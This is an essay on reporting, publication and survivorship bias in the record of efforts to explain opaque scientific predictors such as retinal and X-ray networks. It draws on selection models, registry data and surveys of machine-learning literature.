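# Reporting and survivorship bias in the record of explaining opaque scientific predictors

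## Opaque predictors and the record of attempts to explain them

A neural network can tell a person's sex from a photograph of their retina, but when researchers first reported this, nobody knew what in the photograph made it possible. Such a network is an opaque predictor, meaning a trained model that predicts a scientific or medical quantity from data using features its users don't know. Scientists have later worked out what some of these models had detected, and found that others had detected nothing real. People repeatedly cite a few of these cases as evidence of how often we can understand what a model has found. Those few may not be a fair sample, because researchers publish some results more readily than others and readers remember only some of the published ones.

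An opaque predictor differs from a model that automates what experts already do. A network that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs does a doctor's job. Doctors can list the signs they look for, compare the network's answers with their own and argue about the disagreements. For sex there was no such list. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, point out that retina specialists cannot readily perform the task at all. (An automating model may also use signs that doctors don't, so the line is a bit blurry, but there at least the search starts with candidates.)

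A predictor can be opaque even when all of its parts are visible. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, notes that anyone who holds a neural network can inspect every weight, the numbers that turn an input into an output. But people generally can't read those numbers as statements about eyes or X-rays. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had earlier introduced the term "epistemic opacity" for computer simulations, meaning that a scientist cannot know all the factors that bear on whether to trust a result. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), opacity can also arise merely from restricted access to a model, and it can exist for some users and not for others.

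The share of opaque predictors that people manage to explain matters to scientists who want to learn from these models as well as use them, an aim that *Foundational values for foundation models* (2026) describes as "of extreme interest" in medical imaging research. It also matters to the debate over whether people could understand what more capable AI systems know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) give some reason for hope in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play at a superhuman level, and four top grandmasters got better at solving positions that illustrated those concepts. But Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect superhuman machines to widen the gap between human and machine concepts, and the biologist Matthew Carter, in *The Legibility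 Problem*, worries about discoveries that nobody can use because nobody can interpret them. Surprisingly high accuracy does little to settle the debate. In their essay *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan remark that when a model beats expectations, researchers assume it has found patterns "that no human could have thought of", and that the myth of AI as an alien intelligence makes this easy to believe. They think researchers should be on high alert for errors then. If they are right, some predictors that seem to have found what people cannot grasp are just mistakes, and are not evidence either way about what people can understand.

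### How researchers test a predictor

To build a predictor, researchers collect examples with known answers and split them into training, tuning and test sets. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017), which presented the original retinal network, describes how the model is fitted. The weights start as random numbers. For each training image, the computer compares the model's prediction with the true label, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The researchers use the small tuning set to decide when to stop training. They measure performance on test data that played no part in the fitting, because a model could score perfectly on its training data by memorizing the answers.

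For yes-or-no predictions the usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC). It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\big)$$

Here $s$ is the model's score, $x^{+}$ is a positive case and $x^{-}$ is a negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Poplin and colleagues reported 0.97 for sex, so their network would correctly rank a randomly chosen man and woman about 97 times in 100. AUROC has an advantage over accuracy when one outcome is rare. If one country in a hundred goes to war in a given year, a model that always predicts peace is 99% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5.

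Test data often come from the same clinics and cameras as the training data, so a good score is weak evidence that a model will work elsewhere. External validation means testing a finished model on data from a different place, time or population. Korot and colleagues trained a network that got 86.5% of held-out images right within UK Biobank, a large British health study, but 78.6% of 252 photographs from an eye hospital whose patients had far more eye disease. They describe such drops as typical.

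A more serious worry is leakage, in which a model receives information in training or testing that it would not have in real use, inflating its measured accuracy. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collect examples in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. In one study, researchers predicted high blood pressure using data that included which patients took drugs for it. Another study, on tissue slides, made a claim about new patients but tested its model on patients whose images were also in the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined papers reporting that complex models predicted civil war far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Once they fixed the leakage, the complex models did not do substantively better.

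Saliency maps are images marking the regions that most influenced a model's output. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, treat these heat maps as the prototypical explanation in clinical AI. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, made a similar kind of map by sliding a gray square across retinal photographs and recording how the network's score changed at each position. When eye doctors reviewed the maps of Poplin and colleagues, they saw blood vessels highlighted for age, smoking and systolic blood pressure, but the maps for body mass index and diastolic pressure were less informative, with highlighting that was uniform or ran around the photograph's circular border. Even a clear map shows only a location. If it highlights the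 optic disc (the spot where the nerve leaves the eye), the signal could be the disc's size, color or shape, or the vessels branching out of it.

### What follow-up can find

Follow-up is later work that tries to find out what an opaque predictor relies on, or whether it works at all on new data. Follow-up has four possible outcomes.

A predictor counts as *explained* when follow-up work names features of the thing studied, shows that they predict the outcome on new data, and accounts for a stated share of the model's accuracy. Duede discusses a case from mathematics that comes close. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was related to an algebraic property called its signature, but they did not know precisely how. They trained a network to predict the signature from a list of geometric quantities, and it was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for chance. They then measured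 how strongly the network's error responded to each input. It responded most to three: the real and imaginary parts of a quantity $\mu$, and another quantity $\lambda$. They combined these into a new quantity, the "natural slope" $\mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$, and conjectured a relation between it and the signature, which they could then try to prove without any network. It surely helped that every input was already a named quantity, unlike the pixels in a photograph.

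The outcome is an *artifact* when a predictor's accuracy turns out to come from how people collected or processed the data. For example, DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays could exploit confounding factors instead of signs of disease, as *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* recounts. Accuracy that came from leakage is also an artifact, once somebody finds the leak.

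A predictor *does not hold up* when its reported accuracy largely disappears on reanalysis or new data and nobody identifies a specific artifact. Whether a failure is classed this way or as an artifact depends partly on how hard people looked for the cause, and a case can be reclassified years later.

A predictor is *unexplained after effort* if it keeps working but serious follow-up has not found what it relies on. It is *not followed up* if no public attempt at explanation or outside testing can be found. This second status does not indicate how an investigation would end, so counting these predictors as unexplained after effort would treat a lack of trying as a failure.

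Follow-up work can explain a large or small share of a predictor's accuracy. Dieck and colleagues found that the angles between retinal vessels differ by sex and taught the cue to visitors to an online quiz, who averaged 54% correct, compared with 82.9% for the network. The gap may overstate how much remains unexplained, since people may be bad at judging angles by eye, but it's still hard to call the network explained. *Glyph* (2026), a paper on interpreting clinical models, reports a share of concepts rather than of accuracy. Its researchers tested whether radiology reports could supply a meaning for the internal concepts of one image model, and succeeded for 52.5% of those they tested. They tested only concepts with a statistical link to future disease, and success required 75% accuracy in a discrimination test. Radiologists who looked directly at the images then recognized something in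 many of the concepts that had failed, so the figure depends on the accuracy threshold and on who judges the concepts.

A predictor that is unexplained now may be explained later, so a count taken soon after a batch of predictors appears will tend to show more unexplained cases than a later count of the same batch. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that the features by which networks recognize a patient's racial identity on X-rays were "yet to be uncovered", a statement that described the start of 2023. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) reported a few differences between male and female retinas, although it had described sex as a trait that experts could not see there.

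### From trained model to cited case

A predictor can become a well-known example only after seven steps. Someone builds it, finds that it works and publishes it. Someone then starts follow-up, completes it and publishes the result. Finally, other people cite that result. Cases can drop out at every step, and there's little reason to think they drop out at random.

People build predictors where large labeled datasets exist, which favors some organs and diseases. Those predictors are then selected for performance. In their essay on AI as a tool, Kapoor and Narayanan describe researchers who assume they made a mistake when a model performs poorly and keep adjusting it, but are credulous when it performs well. A model with leakage passes this selection more easily than one without it. Kapoor and Narayanan also see a strong publication bias toward positive results and say that negative results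 are nearly impossible to publish. They have heard from frustrated researchers who could not publish sound models because those models couldn't beat the scores of flawed ones already in print.

Follow-up probably goes to famous or surprising predictors, and it requires access to materials. The same essay cites a survey by Gabelica and colleagues of 1,800 papers with a promise to share data on request; for 93% of them, the data were not shared. Successful attempts are also more likely to be completed, because finding a feature gives a team a clear stopping point. A team that finds nothing has no such point and may drift to other work. Failures that are published can appear as side remarks. Dieck and colleagues reported rejecting one genetic hypothesis about the retinal signal, but in a letter that also reported a positive finding.

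Citation comes last, and a paper can be cited widely before anyone finds its errors. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a cancer paper in *Nature* that had over 600 citations before anyone discovered its leakage. Corrections get much less attention. After a study fails to replicate, 3% of the articles that cite it mention the failure, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's essay. A few results also become standard examples. Glocker and colleagues, for instance, introduce the power of deep learning with the retinal predictions, a network that predicts patients' pain from knee X-rays, and the prediction of race from X-rays.

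The best-known cases don't necessarily overstate how well people understand opaque predictors. A successful explanation makes a good paper, but so does an embarrassing artifact, and a predictor that remains unexplained is useful to anyone arguing that machines know things people can't understand. These selection effects may partly cancel, and a list of them isn't enough to determine the direction of the overall bias.

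Publication bias and survivorship bias are easy to confuse. Publication bias is the tendency for studies with positive or striking results to be published more often than others. It acts when researchers decide whether to submit a paper and when journals decide whether to accept it. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group from the members that passed a selection and remain visible. The person counting the cases makes this error, so a writer who counted only the famous ones would still make it even if journals published everything.

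Drug research shows how much reporting and citation biases can add up. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) used US Food and Drug Administration records, which include unpublished trials because companies must register every trial they intend to use for a drug's approval. The agency had judged 53 of 105 antidepressant trials positive and 52 negative or questionable. All but one of the positive trials were published, compared with only 25 of the others. Ten of those 25 were reported as positive because the articles left out unfavorable outcomes or switched primary and secondary outcomes. Some of the remaining articles put a favorable spin on their results. Articles on 4 of the 77 published trials stated unambiguously that the drug had not beaten the placebo. Positive trials received about three times as many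 citations as negative ones.

Drug companies have more money at stake in their results than most people who train retinal networks, so those numbers don't apply to opaque predictors. The list is still worth copying. A complete list of cases, fixed before anyone knows the outcomes, is a sampling frame. Researchers can use one to calculate a base rate, which is the share of all opaque predictors in a defined group that reach a given outcome. No published base rate of this kind seems to exist.

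## How selective reporting changes the apparent outcomes

What readers see of a field depends on how its opaque predictors would turn out if someone competent examined all of them, and on how often each kind of case reaches print. Let $p_k$ be the share of predictors for which competent follow-up would arrive at outcome $k$, where $k$ is explained, artifact, does not hold up, or unexplained after effort. Let $r_k$ be the chance that someone actually follows up such a predictor and reports the result. In a large field, outcome $k$ then makes up this share of the visible cases:

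$$v_k = \frac{p_k r_k}{\sum_j p_j r_j}$$

The denominator is the average reporting rate over all the predictors. An outcome is over-represented if its own reporting rate is above that average and under-represented if it is below.

Each $r_k$ is a product of the chances of starting, finishing and publishing the follow-up, which is still a simplification. Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, lists 14 steps between carrying out a study and including its data in a combined analysis, and notes that the result can influence the human decisions at every step.

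### An invented example

Suppose a field has 120 opaque predictors. The table gives the outcomes that competent follow-up would find for all of them, and the cases that would become visible under two sets of reporting rates. The numbers are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Outcome (invented numbers) | All 120 predictors | Visible, first set of rates | Visible, second set of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
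| Explained | 42 (35%) | 30 (50%) | 14 (23%) |
| Artifact | 33 (28%) | 15 (25%) | 15 (25%) |
| Does not hold up | 19 (16%) | 10 (17%) | 10 (17%) |
| Unexplained after effort | 26 (22%) | 5 (8%) | 21 (35%) |

Under the first set, readers hear about 71% of the explained predictors (30 of 42) but only 19% of the unexplained ones (5 of 26). Explained predictors therefore make up 50% of the visible record, compared with 35% of the field, and unexplained ones make up 8%, compared with 22%.

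The effect is easier to see in odds. Dividing the visible share of explained cases by the visible share of unexplained ones cancels the denominator:

$$\frac{v_{\text{explained}}}{v_{\text{unexplained}}} = \frac{p_{\text{explained}}}{p_{\text{unexplained}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{explained}}}{r_{\text{unexplained}}}$$

The true odds that a case is explained are 42 to 26, or about 1.6 to 1. Explained cases are reported at about 3.7 times the rate of unexplained ones, so the visible odds are 6 to 1. Modest advantages at several steps can produce a ratio this large without gross suppression. If explained cases are 1.55 times as likely as unexplained ones to get through each of three steps (starting, finishing and publishing), they are about 3.7 times as likely to get through all three.

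The shares depend only on the ratios between the reporting rates. If every rate in the first set were a fifth as large, readers would see 6, 3, 2 and 1 cases instead of 30, 15, 10 and 5, and the percentages would be the same. If every outcome had the same 10% chance of becoming visible, the dozen or so visible cases would be a fair but small and noisy sample. So the fact that nobody follows up most predictors does not by itself show that the visible ones are misleading. A high overall reporting rate somewhat limits the bias, because it leaves the individual rates less room to differ. If 108 of the 120 cases were visible and all 12 missing ones were unexplained, the unexplained share would still be 13%.

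The second set of rates reverses the bias. Perhaps a model that no one can explain makes a more exciting paper than the discovery that a model measures something mundane. Readers now see 21 of the 26 unexplained predictors and 14 of the 42 explained ones, so the odds of explained to unexplained drop from 1.6 to about 0.7. Someone who had only one of the two visible records could not tell which way it was biased, or whether it was biased at all.

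There is some reason to take the reversed case seriously. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, note that editors may prefer results that support their prior beliefs or results that contradict them. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, examined a collection of studies on whether mass deworming increases children's weight. Results showing no significant effect seemed more likely to be included in the collection, but the estimate was noisy, and they could not rule out that there was no selection at all.

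The record can contain too many explained cases and too many artifacts at the same time. Suppose that readers see two-thirds of each (28 explained predictors and 22 artifacts) but only 5 of the predictors that do not hold up and 5 of the unexplained ones. Explained cases then make up 47% of the visible record and artifacts 37%, against true shares of 35% and 28%. This is plausible because both kinds of case give a team a clear stopping point, and the other two don't. Comparing the number of explained cases with the number of artifacts would not reveal the bias, because the ratio between them is unchanged.

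### Why more cases do not help

Collecting more cases in the same way reduces random error but leaves the bias unchanged, because the reporting rates stay the same. With the first set of rates and 60 visible cases, the standard 95% confidence interval for the explained share runs from about 37% to 63%, which nearly reaches the true 35%. With 600 visible cases, the interval narrows to between 46% and 54%, which is further from the true share.

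The statistician Xiao-Li Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact expression for the difference between a sample average and the population average:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the population in the sample, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation between that quantity and being in the sample. For the explained share under the first set of rates, $f$ is one half, so the middle term is 1. The correlation is about 0.31 and $\sigma$ is about 0.48, which gives the error of 15 percentage points. Making the field ten times larger with the same rates changes none of the three terms. Much smaller correlations can also make samples from large populations misleading. Using survey data from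 the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. With a correlation that size, responses from 2.3 million people are about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400.

The expression takes every recorded value as correct. If a team calls a predictor explained when it isn't, that adds a separate error.

Selective reporting also biases meta-analyses, which combine many studies into one estimate. Kicinski, in *How does under-reporting of negative and inconclusive results affect the false-positive rate*, simulated meta-analyses of treatments with no average effect. He made significant positive results four times as likely as others to be included. When the true effects also varied a lot between studies, more than 90% of the meta-analyses of 50 or 100 studies falsely found an average effect. False positives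 became more common as the number of studies in a meta-analysis grew. The usual tests for publication bias, which look for lopsidedness in a plot of the results, detected the bias at most 15% of the time.

Growth in a field may worsen selection bias if people still remember only a handful of cases. The essay *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* observes that you can learn something about a village of 100 people from ten of its stories, but that ten stories from a world of billions are extreme flukes, though all ten may be true. Similarly, ten famous predictors drawn from a hundred would be better evidence than ten drawn from a hundred thousand, assuming people pick the most striking ones in both cases.

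### Delay

A count can mislead even if every result is eventually reported, because some outcomes take longer to reach than others. A team might find an obvious cue within months, but concluding that a predictor is unexplained after serious effort takes repeated failed attempts, perhaps over years. The formula accounts for this delay if $r_k$ is replaced with $r_k F_k(t)$, where $F_k(t)$ is the fraction of the eventual reports on outcome $k$ that have appeared by time $t$.

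Even when every outcome is eventually reported, an early count can be wrong in either direction, depending on how the person counting treats cases that are still open. In the same invented field of 120 predictors, all released at once, 40 outcomes have been reported after two years: 21 of the explained predictors, 11 of the artifacts, 6 of those that do not hold up and 2 of the unexplained ones. Explained cases make up just over half of these reports and unexplained cases make up 5%. Nobody has hidden anything, and the distortion will disappear once the slow cases are reported. But someone who treated the 80 pending cases as unexplained would make the opposite mistake and put the unexplained share at 68%.

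Epidemiologists face a version of this problem whenever they estimate how deadly a new disease is. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two biases with opposite effects. Authorities are more likely to learn of severe cases, which makes the disease look deadlier, but reports of deaths lag behind reports of cases, which makes it look milder. If deaths are reported three weeks after cases and the number of cases doubles every two weeks, dividing deaths by cases gives a figure that is too low by a factor of $2^{3/2}$, or about 2.8.

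The doubling time matters for predictors too. The outcomes of one batch of predictors will become known if everyone waits long enough, but in a fast-growing field most predictors are always new, so a count of the whole field can stay distorted indefinitely. Leaving out predictors whose outcomes are still unknown can also bias the count. Lipsitch and colleagues mention the equivalent for outbreaks, counting only patients known to have died or recovered, and warn that it is biased if severity affects whether anyone learns the outcome.

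Researchers have measured some related delays. According to Cochrane's *How long do clinical trials take to publish their results?*, a review of studies that tracked clinical trials, trials with positive results took 2 years on average to be published, and those with negative or null results took 2.6 years. Korevaar, van Es and colleagues (2016), in *Time to publication among completed diagnostic accuracy studies*, examined studies of how well medical tests detect disease, which are closer to studies of predictors. Among 471 published studies with known completion dates, the median wait was 22 months for those with above-median accuracy and 27 months for the rest. The gap arose before researchers submitted their papers. These figures are little evidence of how long it takes to explain good performance, because they measure only how soon it gets published. A five-month gap would hardly affect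 a count made a decade later, but the gap between an easy explanation and a hard one could be far longer.

### The file drawer and selection models

The worry about missing cases is old. Scargle retells a story in which someone showed Diagoras of Melos the portraits that sailors had left in a temple after surviving shipwrecks, as proof that the gods intervene in human affairs. Diagoras asked where the portraits of the drowned were.

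The best-known statement of the modern version is Rosenthal (1979), *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong no more than 5% of the time. So if a thousand teams look for an effect that doesn't exist, about 50 will get a significant result anyway. In the extreme view that Rosenthal describes, journals publish only those 50, and the other 950 stay in file drawers. In the notation above, the reporting rate is 1 for significant results and 0 for all others.

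Rosenthal could not open the drawers, so he calculated how many studies they would have to contain before a finding was in danger. Each study has a score $Z$, its estimate divided by the estimate's standard error. If $n$ published studies have an average score of $\bar{Z}$, and $m$ unpublished ones average zero, the combined result is only just significant when

$$\frac{n\bar{Z}}{\sqrt{n+m}} = 1.645$$

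If the $m$ that solves this equation is implausibly large, the finding is supposed to be safe. Scargle objects to the assumption that the unpublished studies average zero. When the effect doesn't exist and journals take the top 5% of scores, the remaining 950 scores average about −0.11, which is enough to cancel the published studies completely. By Rosenthal's method, the finding in this example could tolerate about 78 unpublished studies for each published one, yet 19 for each were enough to produce it without any real effect. The objection seems to me decisive against the calculation, but not against the idea of a file drawer of unpublished studies.

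For opaque predictors the drawer also holds the many models that nobody ever tried to explain, and those have no score to average.

Selection models replace the all-or-nothing drawer with a probability of publication for each possible result. In the published version of their paper, Andrews and Kasy (2019), *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, assume that each study has a true effect $\omega$, measured in standard errors, and that its score $z$ falls around $\omega$ in a bell curve $\varphi$. The study then appears with probability $p(z)$. Published scores have the distribution

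$$f(z \mid \omega) = \frac{p(z)\,\varphi(z-\omega)}{E[p(Z^*) \mid \omega]}$$

where $Z^*$ is the score of any study, published or not. This is the visible-share formula for a continuous result, with $p(z)$ in place of $r_k$ and the average publication probability in the denominator.

Replications make it possible to estimate $p(z)$. Suppose that someone repeats every published study at the same size. Without selection, pairs with a significant original and an insignificant repeat should be as common as pairs with the reverse. If $f(a,b)$ is the density of pairs with original score $a$ and repeat score $b$, then

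$$\frac{f(b,a)}{f(a,b)} = \frac{p(b)}{p(a)}$$

and any lopsidedness reveals the relative chances of publication. For 18 laboratory experiments in economics, Andrews and Kasy estimated that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. (The replicators had picked each paper's most important significant finding, so the figure reflects their choice as well as the journals'.) After correction, 12 of the 18 confidence intervals included zero, compared with 2 before.

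The method assumes that replicators report whatever they find. This assumption is reasonable for a project that repeats every eligible paper and publishes all the results together, but it fails if replications are published only when they contradict the original result. The basic model also assumes that publication depends on the reported result and not separately on the true effect. Andrews and Kasy relax this second assumption in the 2017 version.

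Cai and colleagues extend the model to include p-hacking, in which researchers change a result before submitting it. Rerunning a whole experiment until it works always makes the bias worse. Small adjustments to the analysis make the bias worse when selection is weak but can reduce it when selection is strong, because they add barely significant results to the large ones that would have been published anyway.

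Published results and their replications determine only how likely one kind of result is to be published relative to another. That is enough to correct the distorted share of each outcome, but estimating how many studies are missing requires data on unpublished studies.

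## Evidence from registries and literature surveys on unpublished results

Study registries supply some of the missing data, because researchers usually register a study before they know how it will turn out. White, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Planned but ever published?*, used a registry to follow clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a disease. This group is wider than opaque predictors, because it includes regression formulas that anyone can read as well as neural networks.

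### Registered studies that never became papers

White and colleagues found papers for 137 (14.8%) of 928 observational studies registered on clinicaltrials.gov, a public registry that opened in 2000. They selected the 928 from roughly 90,000 observational studies by searching the records for terms such as "deep learning" and "risk score" and reading the 1,465 that matched. About three-quarters of the selected studies were meant to develop a new model, and most of the rest were meant to test an existing one. To find the papers, they searched PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, for each study's registration number, checked papers that investigators had listed themselves, and used a program that suggests likely matches.

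That share underestimates how many studies eventually lead to a paper, because researchers registered about half of the studies between 2020 and 2022 and the search for papers ended in November 2023. White and colleagues therefore counted each study only for the years in which they could observe it, and estimated that 2.8% of studies have a paper two years after they start, 12.3% after five years and about 27% after ten (95% confidence interval 23% to 33%). Only old studies contribute data on the later years, and newer ones seem to be published faster, so the ten-year figure may be somewhat too low for studies that start now.

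Nearly three-quarters of studies are estimated to have no paper after ten years, but many of them may never have produced a result to publish. When White and colleagues downloaded the records, 35% of the studies were still recruiting patients, 12% had not begun to, and only 27% were complete. Another 15% had the status "unknown", which the registry assigns when nobody has kept a record up to date. The ten-year estimate allows for studies that are young but not for studies that stalled, so a project that has been recruiting for nine years counts as unpublished even though it has no finding to report.

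The matching could also miss papers. PubMed covers a little over 80% of peer-reviewed biomedical articles, some papers give the wrong registration number, and White and colleagues excluded preprints. These omissions make publication look rarer than it is. However, researchers don't have to register observational studies, and few do. Those who do may be more likely to finish and publish, so the rate for all planned models may be lower than 27%.

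Even a perfect count of missing papers would not show that the missing results were bad. White and colleagues suggest several reasons why models go unpublished, including too little data, too little money, and journals that reject models with modest scores. Some evidence for the last reason comes from their earlier work, in which they found suspiciously many published AUROC values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, round numbers that people treat as marks of a good model. But the registry doesn't show how many models went unpublished because of poor scores. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the published models work well. The share of all planned models that work well could then be anywhere from 24%, if every unpublished model failed, to 97%, if every one succeeded. The US drug regulator's records on antidepressants were more informative because they contained the results of the unpublished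 trials, whereas White and colleagues had only the plans.

Social scientists have one list of experiments that includes both plans and results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) recounts that Franco and colleagues followed experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation and found that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports that strong results were 60 percentage points more likely than null ones to be written up and 40 points more likely to be published. Much of the loss therefore happened before any journal could reject a paper. If people who train predictors behave similarly, reforming journals would recover only some of the missing results.

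### Machine learning for fluid equations

A survey of published papers can't count the missing ones, but the published results may be so one-sided that they raise suspicion. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed attempts to solve the equations of fluid flow with neural networks. Standard numerical methods already solve these equations, but slowly, and researchers hope a network can produce a good enough answer in less time. These networks are not opaque in the way retinal predictors are, because the equation they approximate is known. They are useful here because anyone can check a claim of success by running a standard method.

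McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared a network with a standard method on speed or the amount of computation needed. In 76 of them (93%), the researchers reported that the network did better, and in four that it did worse. The other two had similar or mixed results.

A fair test has to compare a network with a standard method at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard method can run faster if the user accepts a less accurate answer. It also has to use an efficient standard method, which can be orders of magnitude faster than a poor one. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 comparisons that networks won (79%) broke at least one of these rules. They classed 14 as fair, giving the benefit of the doubt where they were unsure, and thought the other two might be unfair. They also repeated ten of the comparisons, mostly from highly cited articles, with stronger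 standard methods, and the network lost seven of them. One network that was supposedly 12 times faster than the standard method was 35 to 500 times slower. The network in the most cited article was still faster, but by a factor of 7 instead of 1,000.

Comparisons with weak baselines could produce a 93% success rate even if no failures were hidden. McGreivy and Hakim therefore checked whether researchers who knew their method was slower would mention it. They chose physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which learn a solution by reducing how much it violates the equation. Specialists generally accept that PINNs are slower than standard methods at ordinary simulation. In a random sample of 60 PINN articles on fluid-related equations, only 7 (12%) compared efficiency with standard methods at all, and 5 of those did so in the abstract. Of the 76 articles in which networks outperformed standard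 methods, 61 (80%) included the comparison in the abstract.

The contrast between 80% and 8% is somewhat unfair, because an article had to contain a speed comparison to be among the 76, while the PINN articles did not. It's still striking that 53 of 60 articles left out a known disadvantage of the method they were about. McGreivy and Hakim describe their case as evidence of underreporting, not proof, and they don't know whether the pattern extends beyond fluid-related problems.

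In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* (2025), McGreivy recounts trying physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) on a very simple equation from plasma physics as a doctoral student in 2019. The output looked nothing like the exact solution until he had tuned the network extensively, and on slightly harder equations no amount of tuning worked. After a few weeks he messaged a friend at another university, who had also tried PINNs and failed. McGreivy never published his experiments, apart from a poster at an obscure conference. By his account, it took four years for anyone to publish a paper on how PINNs fail. That paper now has almost a thousand citations, which he reads as a sign that many other people had the same trouble.

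Two failures are too few to estimate a failure rate, and someone whose PINNs had worked would have had less reason to write the essay. But McGreivy spent a few weeks trying something that didn't work, and a registry would miss this kind of lost result entirely because nobody registers such attempts.

### Papers accepted before the results

In a Registered Report, reviewers assess the question and methods, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

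The odds of a positive result are 24 to 1 in ordinary papers and about 0.8 to 1 in Registered Reports. If the two kinds of paper test equally plausible hypotheses, a positive result would be about 31 times as likely as a negative one to appear in an ordinary paper. Andrews and Kasy estimated a similar factor, over 30, for economics experiments, though the agreement is probably partly luck. The factor doesn't distinguish publication bias from p-hacking.

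Registered Reports may test less plausible hypotheses than standard papers do, which would give them more negative results even if nobody had ever suppressed one. A promise to publish whatever happens is most valuable to someone with a risky idea, or to someone repeating an experiment that they suspect won't work. Scheel and colleagues call reduced bias only a plausible factor in the difference.

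The objection explains a low figure for Registered Reports better than it explains a figure of 96% for ordinary papers. Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, points out that such high rates conflict with the low statistical power of psychology studies. Power is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. If a share $\pi$ of the hypotheses are true, and 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out positive by chance, then honest reporting gives

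$$\text{share positive} = \pi \times \text{power} + (1-\pi) \times 0.05$$

The share of positive results is largest when every hypothesis is true, and then it equals the average power. So even psychologists who tested only true hypotheses would need an average power of 96% to get positive results 96% of the time. If average power were 50%, the share couldn't exceed 50%, whichever hypotheses they chose. Differences between the hypotheses may well explain some of the gap, but they can't fully explain the 96%.

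A better comparison would pair each Registered Report with an ordinary paper on a similar question, as O'Mahony (2023) set out to do in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*.

The argument from statistical power applies only imperfectly to predictors, because a team that trains a model usually doesn't test one hypothesis once. It can keep adjusting the model until the score looks good, and the score then partly reflects that process of adjustment.

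### Why reported accuracy falls as samples grow

In published studies of models for brain disorders, reported accuracy falls as the number of participants grows, even though training on more examples should improve a model or at least not make it worse. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2025), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, collected the accuracies of models that distinguish patients from healthy people. In their list of 31 studies that used brain scans to detect Alzheimer's disease, reported accuracy averaged about 94% in the ten studies with fewer than 50 participants and about 84% in the eight with more than 200.

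They attribute the decline to overfitting to the test data and publication bias, both of which inflate reported accuracy most in small samples. Overfitting occurs when a team repeatedly checks its model on the test set and adjusts it, until the model fits the quirks of that set. Publication bias matters because accuracy estimates vary more by chance in small samples than in large ones, and if teams publish only the high estimates, readers see mostly lucky results.

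Saidi and colleagues put both into one equation. For a sample of size $n$, the average published accuracy is

$$A + \alpha n^{\beta} + \frac{\zeta}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}\,\psi(n)$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy that models would approach with unlimited data. The term $\alpha n^{\beta}$ is negative and approaches zero as the sample grows, so the first two terms form the true learning curve. The term with $\zeta$ is the boost from overfitting. In the last term, $c/\sqrt{n}$ is the standard deviation of the accuracy estimates, and $\psi(n)$ is the number of standard deviations by which the average rises when results below a publication threshold go unpublished.

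In one of their simulated problems, these terms can make the average published accuracy fall as true accuracy rises. The problem has a ceiling of 78%, with $\alpha = -1.24$, $\beta = -0.76$, $\zeta = 0.45$ and $c = 0.5$. Suppose teams publish only accuracies of at least 80%, a threshold chosen here for illustration. With 25 participants, the true accuracy is 67%. Overfitting adds 9 percentage points and selection adds between 10 and 11, so the average published accuracy is 87%. With 400 participants, the true accuracy is 77%, overfitting and selection add only 2 or 3 points each, and the average published accuracy is 82%.

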